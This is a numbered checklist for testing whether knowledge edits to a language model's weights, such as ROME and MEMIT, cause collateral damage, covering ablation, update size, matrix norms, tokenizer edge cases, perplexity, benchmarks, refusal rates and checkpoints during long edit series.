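1. Ablate the intended site on unrelated tasks and ordinary text, and compare the damage with that from ablating other components of the same type, one at a time. If the intended site stands out, it probably does general-purpose work, and another layer may be a better choice. A good result doesn't make the edit safe, because editing a component is different from removing it.

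2. Calculate the update without applying it. Check that the formula uses the same key throughout, then compare the denominator and the size of the update with those of other edits in the same layer. A denominator close to zero can cause sudden collapse. The developer can also calculate the share of the edit that other keys would receive, including keys from first tokens and from names that end in the same token as the subject.

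3. During a series of edits, track how the whole matrix changes. Xu and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT greatly increased both the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, and its condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches different inputs. Rapid growth is a warning sign. Stable values aren't proof of safety, though, because multiplying the matrix by a random rotation would leave both numbers unchanged and still scramble its output.

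4. Test prompts that open with the edited subject, with and without the marker that the tokenizer normally puts first. Include subjects that end in a period, and ordinary text with many periods and line breaks. Keys at these positions can differ greatly from those used to calculate the edit.

5. Measure perplexity on several kinds of text, and look at the worst passages as well as the average. This quickly reveals a collapse. It can miss more selective damage, such as DeepSeek-R1's loss of mathematical ability after the removal of ten experts.

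6. Run general benchmarks that require the model to write out its answers, and count how many previously correct answers it now gets wrong. Arithmetic and rare facts should be among the questions, since they suffered most in the curvature experiment. Some prompts should mention the edited fact before asking about something else, because this exposes side effects that the usual test of neighbouring facts misses.

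7. Count refusals of dangerous requests separately from refusals of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing are both damaged, but a combined score could make them look alike. For comparison, make a random change of the same size to the same matrix. If refusals fall equally after both changes, the disturbance to the weights is a more likely cause than the new fact.

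During a series of edits, the developer should repeat the last three tests at regular intervals and save a copy of the weights each time. In Suresh and Hariharan's study, all four models passed the usual editing tests after 2,000 edits but scored at chance after 5,000, so passing early is weak evidence that a model will withstand later edits.
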